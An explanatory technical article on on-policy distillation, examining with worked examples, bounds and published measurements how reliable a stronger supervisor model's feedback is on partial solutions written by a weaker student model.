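# Reliability of a stronger supervisor's feedback on states reached by a weaker student

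## Who supervises whom, and what is the feedback?

Developers often train a small language model (the student) with the help of a larger one (the supervisor, called the "teacher" in most technical papers). The student writes an answer, the supervisor scores it or comments on it, and a training algorithm shifts the student towards whatever scored well. This method relies on the supervisor's feedback being right about text that the supervisor did not write and might never have written.

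Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 4) = x + 6. It copies out the equation in line one and expands it to 3x − 12 = x + 6 in line two. In line three it loses a sign and writes 2x = −6 instead of 2x = 18, which leads to x = −3 in line four. The supervisor would have solved this equation easily (the answer is 9), but here it has to score line four, which follows correctly from line three but gives the wrong answer to the problem. The best line four would probably have been a remark that line three looks off. It is hard to guess in advance how much probability the supervisor gives to such a remark after three lines that read like an ordinary derivation.

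A model's state is everything it has before it at a given moment. For a model answering a question, the state is the prompt plus the partial answer, or prefix. For an agent that uses tools or plays a game, it is the history of actions and observations so far. A rollout is one complete answer or episode. The supervisor is clearly stronger than the student at the opening state, which contains only the problem, but it may not be a good guide after the student has written three lines. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that supervisors often carry on from a student's error, even on problems they can solve from scratch.

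### Why students train on their own states

Developers could avoid the difficulty by having the supervisor write solutions for the student to copy, so that every state in the training data is one the supervisor reached itself. But when the student later works alone, it has to continue from its own text, and its first mistake puts it in a state unlike any in the training data. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose superb moves occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

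The cost of this mismatch has a known worst case, which comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner copies an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose that the learner departs from the expert's action with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. Then its total cost J(π) can exceed the expert's, J(π*), by an amount that grows with the square of the horizon:

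$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound holds because the learner has T chances to depart from the expert, and its training doesn't constrain what it does after a departure. A single mistake can therefore lead to mistakes on all the remaining steps. The bound is tight, meaning that some problems do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which an error rate of 1 in 100, measured with correct inputs, leads to about 29 expected mistakes over 100 steps when the predictor has to use its own outputs as inputs. The expected number would be one if the errors stayed isolated.

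Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the algorithm records the states it reaches, the expert names the action it would take in each of them, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. This repeats until the learner has practised on the kind of states it gets itself into. The guarantee then becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

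where ε is now the learner's rate of departure on its own states. The new quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task, T. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with T². One of the two games on which Ross and colleagues tested DAgger was a kart race with a human expert, and a human driver can usually steer a drifting kart back onto the road. A sign error in a derivation can be harder to recover from, because every later line can follow correctly from the one before and the answer still be wrong. Whether a stronger supervisor's feedback on a weaker student's states can be trusted depends largely on whether the supervisor can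 recover from those states within a few steps.

For a task where only the final answer counts, u is the largest drop in the supervisor's chance of finishing correctly that one of the student's tokens (a word or piece of a word) can cause. If the student departs from the supervisor once on average in a 1,000-token answer, the bound on the extra failure rate is u. That might be 0.02 for a supervisor that recovers from nearly any mistake. It could be close to 1 for one that fails to recover from a dropped minus sign, in which case the bound guarantees almost nothing. The theorem applies only loosely to language models, since it counts disagreements with an expert's chosen action and a language model spreads its probability over many actions. But researchers can easily measure the relevant quantity by letting the supervisor finish the answer many times from a given state and counting how often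 it ends up right. This share is the supervisor's continuation accuracy at that state, which *Recovering Reliable Supervision* calls recoverability.

Ross and colleagues also note that u can never exceed 1 if the only cost is disagreement with the expert. So a student can match its supervisor almost perfectly on its own states, with a training loss near zero, and still fail the task, because the supervisor would have failed from there as well. A low loss is therefore evidence of the student's competence only where the supervisor is competent.

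### From DAgger to on-policy distillation

Two papers of June 2023 brought the idea to large language models. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) treated distillation (training a small model to match a large one's output probabilities) as imitation learning with an expert who can be consulted at any time. They used a T5 model of about 3 billion parameters to supervise T5 students of 77 to 800 million. Training on the students' own outputs gave roughly twice the improvement of the older methods on summarisation, translation and arithmetic. As a practical form of the recovery condition, they said the student should already write text of adequate quality for the teacher to give feedback on, so they fine-tuned every student first.

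Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, settled on the loss that most later work uses. At each state the loss compares two probability distributions over the next token, the student's and the supervisor's, and the comparison can run in either direction. Forward KL (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) pushes the student to cover everything that the supervisor might write, which a small model lacks the capacity to do. Reverse KL penalises the student for putting probability on tokens that the supervisor rates as unlikely, so the student can settle for a part of the supervisor's repertoire and do that part well. In its usual form the objective of on-policy distillation is

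$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a rollout that the student π_θ generates, s_t is the state before token t, and π_T is the supervisor. The student's rollout determines the states, and the supervisor supplies the target at each one.

On-policy distillation is popular because it takes little compute. The supervisor generates no text and needs only a single pass over the student's finished text to compute its probability for every token. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics benchmark, reinforcement learning took their model to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation took it to 74.4% in 1,800. Fu, Huang and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash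 and GLM-5 among the other models whose developers have reported using the method or a close variant. The method works well on average despite any flaws in the feedback.

### What the signal does to a single token

In practice many implementations look only at the token that the student actually wrote, y_t, and compute

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

A positive value makes the token more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. Suppose the student writes a useful token to which it gave probability 0.2, and the supervisor gives the same token 0.6. The signal is log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, or +1.10, so the update reinforces the token. This is how the method is meant to work, with a better-informed supervisor giving feedback on the exact token that matters.

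The algebra example shows what can happen after a slip. The probabilities below are invented, but nothing about them is exotic.

| Token the student writes | Supervisor's probability | Student's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lost sign in line three | 0.02 | 0.30 | −2.71 |
| "−3" in line four, after "x =" | 0.97 | 0.70 | +0.33 |
| "Wait" at the start of line four | 0.30 | 0.01 | +3.40 |

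The supervisor gives the slip a heavy penalty, as it should, but gives the wrong answer, x = −3, a small reward. A stronger model divides −6 by 2 more reliably than a weaker one, so at this state its competence makes its feedback push the student towards the wrong answer.

Thinking Machines Lab shows a milder case from a real run. The student is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan and treats the question as pure arithmetic. The supervisor, a 235-billion-parameter model that answers the question correctly on its own, penalises the tokens that start the misguided lines of reasoning. It does not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the text before it.

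This is defensible, because the division was correct and the penalty fell on line three, where the fault lay. A student that stops losing signs will never reach the bad state. But this works only for errors that the supervisor catches as they happen and that training then removes. Some errors will remain, and the student was trained on its own states to learn what to do after them. To teach it that, the supervisor has to give the repair a higher probability in line four than the student does. The table shows the hopeful case, where the supervisor does this for "Wait". If it gave "Wait" the same 0.01 as the student, the signal would be zero, and nothing in training would teach the student to go back to line three.

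Even in the hopeful case, the feedback has less effect than it seems, because a student that writes "Wait" once in a hundred attempts receives the +3.40 only that often. Computing the whole sum over the vocabulary reduces the noise but leaves the average update unchanged, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that, as a result, suppressing a token the supervisor rates as unlikely does not show the student what to write instead. Some methods therefore add the supervisor's top choices to the loss, which helps only if those choices are good at that state.

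Gu and colleagues found a cruder version of the problem in 2023. Their students, especially small ones, sometimes produced degenerate text such as repeated phrases, and the supervisor scored it highly because a language model gives high probability to another repetition once a phrase has repeated several times. They let the supervisor choose part of the tokens during sampling, with a weight of 0.2, which kept rollouts away from such states. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is probable under the supervisor. This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' finding, since more repetition is also probable under the supervisor when the prefix is repetitive.

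A separate weakness, unrelated to strange states, is that a step towards a better supervisor under reverse KL can make the student worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves this using a construction with three possible answers, which are excellent (worth 1), mediocre (0.5) and bad (0). Suppose the student chooses these with probabilities 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30, for an average of 0.375, and the supervisor with 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, for an average of 0.525. The student puts far too much weight on the mediocre answer, so the update removes some. About three quarters of what it removes goes to the bad answer, because an answer's gain scales with the probability it already has, and the student's average falls. Training that ran to the end would still reach the supervisor's 0.525, so the problem concerns individual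 updates and training that stops early. Even so, a drop in the student's performance does not by itself prove that the supervisor was wrong.

### Judgments, critiques and continuations

Song and Zheng distinguish supervisors by what they provide: an answer to copy, a judgment of what the student wrote, or a probability distribution over the next token. A judgment of the whole rollout, such as "wrong", carries the least information. It applies equally to the correct expansion in line two and the lost sign in line three, so the student needs many attempts to find the error. However, a judge who checks the final answer and knows that it should be 9 will always reject x = −3.

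A written critique can hold more than either, including which line is wrong, why, and what should replace it. Agrawal and colleagues describe the common method for turning such feedback into a training signal, which works equally for program error logs, hints and worked solutions. A copy of the model receives the feedback as additional context, and the student is trained to match the copy's next-token probabilities without seeing the feedback itself. The supervisor is therefore the copy that has read the critique, and its feedback reaches the student as token probabilities.

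These kinds of feedback draw on different abilities, and a supervisor can have one without another. *Recovering Reliable Supervision* builds its method on a supervisor that recognises errors in a prefix but still follows them when it continues. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) reports a different split in agents that act over many turns. At the turns where an untrained student's choices diverged most from the supervisor's, the supervisor could take over and still finish the task, but its plain next-token scores did not penalise the student for delaying by hedging or searching more. When the researchers put one of the supervisor's own successful finishes into its context, it assigned lower probability to the student's delaying words.

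That second result complicates the picture from DAgger, where the expert names the action it would take to recover, so an expert that can recover also gives good advice. A language model's score for the student's next token only measures how plausible the token is as a continuation. One more search is a plausible next step, and it does little harm to a supervisor that will eventually finish the task, but it is bad advice for a student that may search until its turns run out. High continuation accuracy therefore makes a supervisor's scores more credible but doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. Low continuation accuracy is a reason to doubt the scores, but not necessarily the supervisor's critiques.

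### Which of the two is stronger

Research on AI safety often studies the opposite arrangement, in which the supervisor is weaker than the student. This is what "weak-to-strong" normally means. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong models on labels from weak ones, as a stand-in for humans who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the performance gap between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Most of the evidence about feedback on student-written states is instead strong-to-weak, with the stronger party as supervisor.

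The distillation literature also uses the term for a weaker supervisor and a stronger student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) distilled a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 towards a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor that scored 51.3%. The student's score fell to about 50%. It rose to 63.1% when they instead transferred only the difference between the small model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. So a weaker model can provide useful supervision, provided that the student does not simply imitate it.

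A supervisor needs more than a higher score to be useful. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that it must also offer capabilities that are new to the student, and that the two need compatible patterns of reasoning. From the student's perspective, supervisors of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from the same family had indistinguishable output distributions. In this literature, "stronger" means better at solving problems from the beginning, which is a loose guide to how useful the feedback is at any particular state.

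Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot easily evaluate. Researchers try to improve the supervisor's judgment, for instance by having one model criticise another's output or splitting a problem into parts small enough to check.

Scalable oversight and on-policy distillation both raise the question of whether feedback is reliable in situations where the supervisor has little experience. A person reviewing a million lines of machine-written code lacks experience because the work is beyond them, while the algebra student's supervisor lacks it because it would not have made the student's sign error. The cases are only partly analogous, because the algebra supervisor can solve the problem and may merely fail to use that ability, whereas the reviewer may not have the ability at all. The experiments of Burns and colleagues do not connect the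 two cases either, because their weak supervisors labelled a fixed set of examples and never had to respond to anything the strong student had written.

When a strong supervisor works with a student on mathematics problems, researchers can stop the student mid-solution, let the supervisor finish, and compare the result with the known answer. They can also check whether the supervisor's confidence at that state was warranted. Researchers can't do this for work that nobody can assess, which is why the measurements so far come almost entirely from strong supervisors and problems with known solutions.

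## How well does a stronger supervisor continue from a weaker student's states?

To estimate continuation accuracy, researchers cut a student's rollout at some point and have the supervisor finish it several times. If 12 of 16 continuations are right, the estimate is 0.75. In symbols, for a state s,

$$\Lambda^T(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,r(y)\,]$$

where y is the finished solution and r(y) is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At the opening state this is just the supervisor's ordinary accuracy on the problem.

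A supervisor that ignores the student's lines and starts again from the top still gets full credit if its answer is right, so the measure can overstate how well the supervisor continues from the student's states. The measure is also noisy. With 16 continuations and a true rate of 0.5, the standard error at a single state is 0.125, so only averages over many states mean much. Finally, the measure takes a lot of compute. The first experiment below needed 38,400 supervisor continuations to cover 300 rollouts, whereas on-policy distillation normally needs no text from the supervisor.

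### Right and wrong rollouts

The most detailed measurement comes from *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*. The supervisor was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been distilled from it for 80 steps. The student attempted 900 mathematics problems once each. The researchers randomly drew 150 correct and 150 incorrect rollouts from these attempts, excluding any that hit the length limit. They cut each rollout at the start and at the seven paragraph breaks nearest to each eighth of its length, then had each model write 16 continuations from every cut.

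The supervisor's accuracy never fell below 0.93 along the correct rollouts. For the incorrect ones, the researchers split the problems by whether the supervisor could solve them at least half the time on its own. On the solvable problems, which supplied 85 of the 150 incorrect rollouts, its accuracy fell from 0.82 at the start to 0.29 at the last cut. (The 0.82 may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 16 continuations to sort the problems and to calculate the figure.) On the other 65 rollouts, it fell from 0.14 to 0.05. In a repeat with a 0.6-billion-parameter student, accuracy on solvable problems similarly fell from 0.89 to 0.38.

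The researchers knew in advance that these rollouts ended badly, so a later cut is more likely to come after the fatal mistake. The student's own accuracy shows the same effect, falling from 0.34 to 0.10 along the incorrect rollouts on solvable problems and rising from 0.81 to 0.94 along the correct ones. The figure of 0.29 is therefore the supervisor's accuracy late in a rollout that is going wrong, and is weak evidence about its accuracy on late states in general.

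This result bears on u, the term in the imitation learning bound for the damage a single wrong action can do. Cuts spaced an eighth of a rollout apart are too coarse to identify which token did the damage. But an average fall of 0.53 is consistent with some rollouts in which one wrong token removes nearly all of the supervisor's chance of success.

Roughly a third of the student's training tokens come from states where the supervisor rarely reaches the right answer. The researchers assigned every token to the cut before it. Incorrect rollouts hold 61% of all training tokens, and 53% of the tokens in those rollouts follow a cut where the supervisor's continuation accuracy is below 0.2. That 53% amounts to about 32% of all training tokens (0.53 × 0.61).

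That third includes problems that were too hard for the supervisor from the beginning, so the student's mistakes don't explain all of it. Correct rollouts hold the other 39% of the tokens, and 21% of the tokens in incorrect rollouts follow cuts where the supervisor's accuracy is at least 0.8. In total, about half of the training tokens are at states where the supervisor usually succeeds.

### Continuing an error and recognising it

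When the supervisor fails to correct the student's work, it often gives the same wrong answer as the student. This happened in 1% of the supervisor's solutions from the opening state and 35% of those from the last cut, which are 8% and 50% of its failures at those points. In the algebra example, the supervisor would receive 2x = −6, divide correctly and report x = −3. A shared misconception about the problem is an unlikely explanation, because the supervisor rarely gave the student's wrong answer when it started from the opening state.

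Half of the failures did not end in the student's wrong answer, though. With the 0.6-billion-parameter student, the share of all continuations ending in that answer rose only from 0 to 15%, which is about a quarter of the failures at the last cut. A supervisor may accept the student's error but later diverge from the student and reach a different answer. Matching final answers would miss such cases, so the 50% and 25% figures probably underestimate how often errors carry over.

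The supervisor did much better when asked to find errors. It received each prefix as a student's work, with numbered paragraphs, and had to list any genuine mistakes without seeing the right answer. A second model, Qwen3-8B, which did see the answer, judged 73% to 81% of the flagged errors valid. This share barely depended on how well the supervisor could continue from the same text. It was 73% where continuation accuracy was below 0.2 and 74% where it was at least 0.8.

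The paper concludes that the supervisor's ability to identify errors "remains largely intact", which goes somewhat further than the data support. The paper measures precision, the share of flagged errors that are real, and not how many errors the supervisor missed. A critic that flagged one blatant error and missed three others would score 100%. The judge also accepted flags on lines that only repeated or built on an earlier mistake. And prefixes from which the supervisor fails presumably contain more wrong lines, which makes it easier to flag a real error. Precision could therefore stay constant even if the supervisor lost some skill. But a critic misled as thoroughly as the continuations suggest should have found very few errors, and this one found real errors most of the time.

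The two tasks differ in how they present the student's text as well as in the instruction. For the continuations, the text appeared in the supervisor's own turn, as though the supervisor had written it. For the critiques, it appeared in the user's message, labeled as a student's solution. To fix an error while continuing, a model has to interrupt a derivation that appears to be its own, at a point where the obvious next line is more algebra. This probably accounts for a good part of the contrast, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of presenting the text as a student's work from the effect of telling the supervisor to look for mistakes.

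### Averages over all of a student's rollouts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, measured the same quantity, which they called "recovery accuracy", without sorting rollouts by whether they ended well. They took one student rollout for each problem in five competition sets, kept 25, 50, 75 or 90% of its tokens, and averaged over 16 continuations. In the first of two pairings, Qwen3-4B continued from the text of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of the same size that has had only the initial training on raw text. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter model continued from the text of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

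| Share of the student's rollout kept | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (supervisor alone) | 60.99% | 46.63% |
| 25% | 32.76% | 40.32% |
| 50% | 28.91% | 37.08% |
| 75% | 24.82% | 37.73% |
| 90% | 22.36% | 36.51% |
| Student alone | 12.49% | 29.58% |

With half a student rollout in front of it, Qwen3-4B loses more than half of its accuracy and becomes the worse of the two supervisors, although it is clearly the better one when it works alone. Anyone choosing between them on benchmark scores would pick the one that copes worse with its student's text. (The comparison is loose, since each supervisor faced a different student.)

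The bottom row of the table is the baseline for the supervisor's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that a student continuing from its own randomly sampled prefix produces another sample of its own work, so its average accuracy should be the same at every cut. Distillation can help only as far as the supervisor beats this level. Qwen3-4B leads its student by 48.50 points when given only the problem and by 9.87 points at the 90% cut. For the DeepSeek pair, the lead shrinks from 17.05 points to 6.93.

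The student's flat line is derived rather than measured, and the derivation is exact only for cuts after a fixed number of tokens. The position of a cut at 90% of a rollout depends on the rollout's final length. If wrong solutions tend to run long, a late cut in a long rollout is a sign that the solution is going wrong, and the student's true accuracy from such cuts would be a little lower than the flat line. The supervisor's remaining lead would then be somewhat larger than 9.87 points.

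The mix of right and wrong rollouts explains little of why Qwen3-4B lost 39 points and the DeepSeek supervisor only 10. Judging by the students' own accuracies, about 88% of the rollouts were wrong in the Qwen pairing and about 70% in the DeepSeek pairing, too small a difference to account for a drop nearly four times as large. The DeepSeek models both learned their way of reasoning from the same source, so the supervisor was continuing text much like its own, while Qwen3-4B was continuing the output of a base model.

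Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model deliberates at length before writing a solution, may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether it was on. If it was, a prefix that already reads like a finished solution could have led Qwen3-4B to skip its usual deliberation. This is a guess, but it would fit the timing, since 28 of the 39 points were lost by the first cut.

### Length, difficulty, error or style?

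A supervisor could do worse when continuing from a student's prefix for several reasons. The prefix makes the context longer, the problem may be hard anyway, and the prefix may contain a mistake or be written in a way the supervisor never writes. The available studies differ widely in how well they control for these factors.

Length alone is the weakest candidate explanation for the drop in the supervisor's accuracy. *Recovering Reliable Supervision* used correct rollouts as a control, and the supervisor's accuracy held up throughout them. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the same split on four sets of mathematics problems, with accuracy declining markedly along incorrect rollouts and staying level or improving along correct ones. However, the control in *Recovering Reliable Supervision* matches relative position, not the number of tokens.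 Its incorrect rollouts appear to be a good deal longer, since 354 of the 900 ended in a wrong answer while incorrect rollouts hold 61% of the training tokens. A late cut in an incorrect rollout therefore usually comes after more text than a late cut in a correct one.

Zhang and colleagues do not have the supervisor continue from its own prefixes, and they acknowledge that without this control they cannot separate the effect of the text's source from the effects of its length or the difficulty of continuing. Their argument about the student suggests that a supervisor continuing from its own random prefixes should score about as well as it does alone, which for Qwen3-4B means about 61% at every cut. That result would rule out length as the cause. It would not separate the effect of errors from that of style, because the supervisor's own prefixes would contain both fewer errors and more familiar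 wording. Separating those effects would require the supervisor's own wrong rollouts, or student rollouts reworded in the supervisor's style with the mistakes left in.

Problem difficulty can explain why a curve starts low, but it doesn't easily explain why the curve falls, because each study uses the same problems at every cut. When *Recovering Reliable Supervision* splits problems by initial success, the curve also falls steeply for problems that the supervisor can usually solve. The result from Wang and colleagues is more striking. Their supervisor is a copy of the student with the reference solution in its prompt, so no problem should be too hard for it, but its accuracy still declined along incorrect rollouts.

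In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same types of supervisor and student as *Recovering Reliable Supervision* and gave the supervisor extra reinforcement learning on whole problems. The supervisor became better at solving problems alone but made only limited gains when continuing from student prefixes. Continuing another model's unfinished work therefore seems to be a partly separate skill. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since practice on student prefixes raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy at the 90% cut to 47.68% while its accuracy on problems without a prefix fell. Many of the states at that cut were evidently recoverable for a model of that size.

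There is good evidence that misleading content harms a model's reasoning even when it is written in the model's own style. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) took a model's correct solutions, cut them at various points, and inserted a passage that the same model had written about a different question. Across 15 open models, accuracy fell from 100% to 74.9% on a shared set of mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. Student errors such as a lost minus sign are subtler than a passage about another question, so they may not cause a drop of the same size.

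Li and Goyal's results also give little reason to expect that a stronger supervisor would avoid this problem. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best mathematics scores of the 15 models, recovered in only 33.4% of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a twentieth of the parameters and much lower scores, recovered in 98.4%. Benchmark rank was almost no use for predicting recovery, although several strong models did reasonably well, so higher scores did not consistently go with worse recovery.

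The evidence is mixed on whether unfamiliar style hurts a model's continuation, because text from another model can also improve it. In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a supervisor and a student each continue from the other's partial solutions on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The supervisor, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scores 85.8% alone, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student scores 73.8%. The supervisor got worse as the student's prefix grew longer, while the student got better as the supervisor's prefix grew longer. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) also reports that untrained base models did better on AIME 2024 when they continued from the opening of an 8-billion-parameter model's solution. These openings left out at least the last 512 tokens of each solution so that they were unlikely to contain the answer.

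These tests show that foreign text need not hurt overall, but they don't rule out some harm from the unfamiliar wording. A good prefix already contains part of the solution, and this benefit could easily hide a moderate loss. The correct rollouts in *Recovering Reliable Supervision* are better evidence, since the student wrote those too and the supervisor handled them well. But that student had been trained for 80 steps to write like this supervisor, so its text was probably less foreign than a fresh student's would be. Zhang and colleagues used students that had not started distillation, and in one of their two pairings the loss was far greater.

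Errors in the prefix are therefore the best-supported cause. They explain both the difference between right and wrong rollouts and the copied answers. Style could also contribute, particularly when the student is a base model.

### Useful token scores at bad states

A continuation accuracy of 0.29 doesn't imply that most of the supervisor's feedback is bad, because continuation accuracy measures success on whole solutions, while the feedback scores single tokens. A supervisor can fail from a state because it omits one necessary correction, even though its scores for the hundreds of other tokens encourage sound algebra. For example, when it rewards the student for dividing −6 by 2 correctly, it supports a wrong answer to the current problem but also reinforces a skill the student needs for later problems.

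In the algebra example, the supervisor writes "Wait" with probability 0.30 after the lost sign. Suppose that "Wait" always leads to the right answer and that nothing else does. The supervisor's continuation accuracy is then only 0.30, yet its score for "Wait" is the strongest and most useful in the example. The supervisor also gives the wrong answer a small reward. Low continuation accuracy can therefore accompany both useful and misleading scores, so a developer can't use it to decide which tokens to keep.

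*Recovering Reliable Supervision* directly tested whether the ordinary scores favour corrections after a student's error, and found that they do, slightly. At 132 points after an error, the researchers compared a 64-token continuation that continued the error to one that corrected it. The correction's signal was higher by 0.24 per token on average (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.29). This means that the ratio of the supervisor's probability to the student's was about 1.27 times as high per token for the correction as for the error.

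How the supervisor compares with the student at the same state also matters. A supervisor that succeeds 29% of the time is a poor guide, but still a better one than a student that succeeds 10% of the time. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that distillation from the original Qwen3-4B raised the student's accuracy from 12.49% to 31.52%, even though the supervisor's accuracy at the halfway cut was only 28.91%. The student could end up above 28.91% because better early steps keep it out of many of the states where its supervisor fails.

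The original DeepSeek supervisor had the higher accuracy at every cut after the start, but its lead over its student was much smaller, and distillation improved that student only from 29.58% to 30.20%. With two pairings, this pattern is only suggestive. If it holds up, a developer deciding whether feedback at a given state is worth having should consider the supervisor's lead over the student there as well as the supervisor's success rate.

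## Is unfamiliarity the cause, and does keeping to familiar states cure it?

If a supervisor's feedback gets worse on text it would not have written, developers could train the student on text the supervisor did write. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method for agents called ReOPD (Replayed-Prefix On-Policy Distillation). The method gives the student a history that the supervisor produced earlier, has the student write one turn, and trains it on the supervisor's scores for that turn.

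Keeping to states familiar to the supervisor gives the student less practice in situations of its own making, and that practice was the reason for on-policy training. The supervisor may be unreliable on the student's histories, and although it is presumably reliable on its own histories, the student may never reach them. Liao and colleagues call this dilemma the "prefix trap". Their argument for leaning towards the supervisor's histories starts from a bound with one term for each problem.

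### A bound with two terms

Suppose every state had an ideal target, the distribution over next actions that the student should learn. The ideal objective would then be the student's loss against this target, averaged over the states the student reaches. Actual training has to use the supervisor's target instead, and may use other states.

Take one step of a task. Let f(s) be the student's loss against the ideal target at state s, and g(s) its loss against the supervisor. Let d be the student's occupancy (the distribution of states it reaches at that step) and ρ the distribution of states used in training. Subtracting and adding the average of f over the training states splits the gap between the two objectives:

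$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[g]=\big(\mathbb{E}_{d}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[f]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[g]\big)$$

The first bracket keeps the target fixed and changes the states. Its size depends on the total-variation distance TV(d, ρ), which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no states in common. If f never exceeds B in absolute value, the first bracket is at most 2B times this distance. The second bracket keeps the states fixed and changes the target. If ε(s) = |f(s) − g(s)| is the supervisor's error at a state, the second bracket is at most the average of ε over the training states. Hence

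$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[g]\big|\;\le\;2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d,\rho)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\varepsilon]$$

and the bound for a whole task adds this up over the steps.

Training on the student's own states makes the first term zero but leaves the supervisor's full error on those states. Training on the supervisor's states should reduce the error, at the price of a positive first term. With B = 1 and some invented figures, the better choice changes during the task:

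| | Bound on the student's states | Bound on the supervisor's states |
|---|---|---|
| Early step | 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 | 2(0.05) + 0.02 = 0.12 |
| Late step | 0 + 0.50 = 0.50 | 2(0.20) + 0.05 = 0.45 |

At the early step, the student has had little time to make mistakes, so switching to the supervisor's states does more harm than good. By the late step, the supervisor's error on the student's states has grown to 0.50, and using the supervisor's states works slightly better.

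This doesn't prove that the supervisor's states are better at the late step, because 0.45 and 0.50 are only upper limits on the true gap. The ranking can also depend on how tight the proof is. KL divergence is never negative, and the factor of 2 is unnecessary for a loss between 0 and B. Suppose the distance at the late step were 0.30 instead of 0.20. The published bound would then be lower for the student's states (0.50 against 0.65), but the tighter bound, without the factor of 2, would be lower for the supervisor's (0.35 against 0.50).

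Real distances are probably much larger than 0.30, because two models rarely produce the same history word for word over several turns. When the distance is near 1, the bound allows almost any gap. The bound describes the trade-off well, but a developer can't use it to choose the training states.

### How replay works, and what the schedule measures

In ReOPD, the supervisor first works through the training tasks with its tools, and its actions and the tool outputs are saved. A developer who trained the supervisor by reinforcement learning already has these records. For each update, ReOPD cuts off a saved history before some turn t. The student writes turn t, and the supervisor scores each token. The student's turn never runs in the environment, so training involves no tool calls. Liao and colleagues report rollouts at least four times as fast as in ordinary on-policy distillation.

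ReOPD also has to decide how often to train on each turn. The theory recommends a compromise between the student's occupancy d and the supervisor's occupancy d_T:

$$\rho^*(s)\;\propto\; d(s)^{\gamma}\,d_T(s)^{1-\gamma}$$

Here γ = 1 gives the student's states and γ = 0 the supervisor's. Since the saved histories all come from the supervisor, each needs a weight of (d/d_T)^γ to reproduce the compromise. The tool outputs cancel out of this ratio, because a tool responds to an action in the same way whichever model took it. What remains is

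$$\hat r_t=\prod_{k<t}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_T(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

which compares how likely the student and the supervisor were to take the supervisor's saved actions a_k. The supervisor chose those actions, so most of the factors are below 1 and the product shrinks with every turn. The exact weights are noisy, so ReOPD replaces them with a simple decay and samples turn t with probability proportional to κ^t, normally with κ = 0.6. On a long history, the first turn then receives 40% of the training, the first three turns 78%, and the tenth turn 0.4%.

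Liao and colleagues call this schedule reliability-aware, but it doesn't measure reliability. They acknowledge that the supervisor's true error is "generally unobserved" and use its support as a surrogate, meaning how likely the supervisor was to reach a given history itself. This measures familiarity, which is an imperfect surrogate because a supervisor can be wrong in situations it often reaches and right in ones it would never have reached.

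The decay gives late turns less weight because the student would probably have left the supervisor's path by then, which makes those turns less relevant to the student. It doesn't track how familiar a turn is to the supervisor. In a replayed history, the supervisor produced every earlier turn, whether the current turn is 2 or 12. The decay therefore isn't evidence that the supervisor's scores are worse at late turns.

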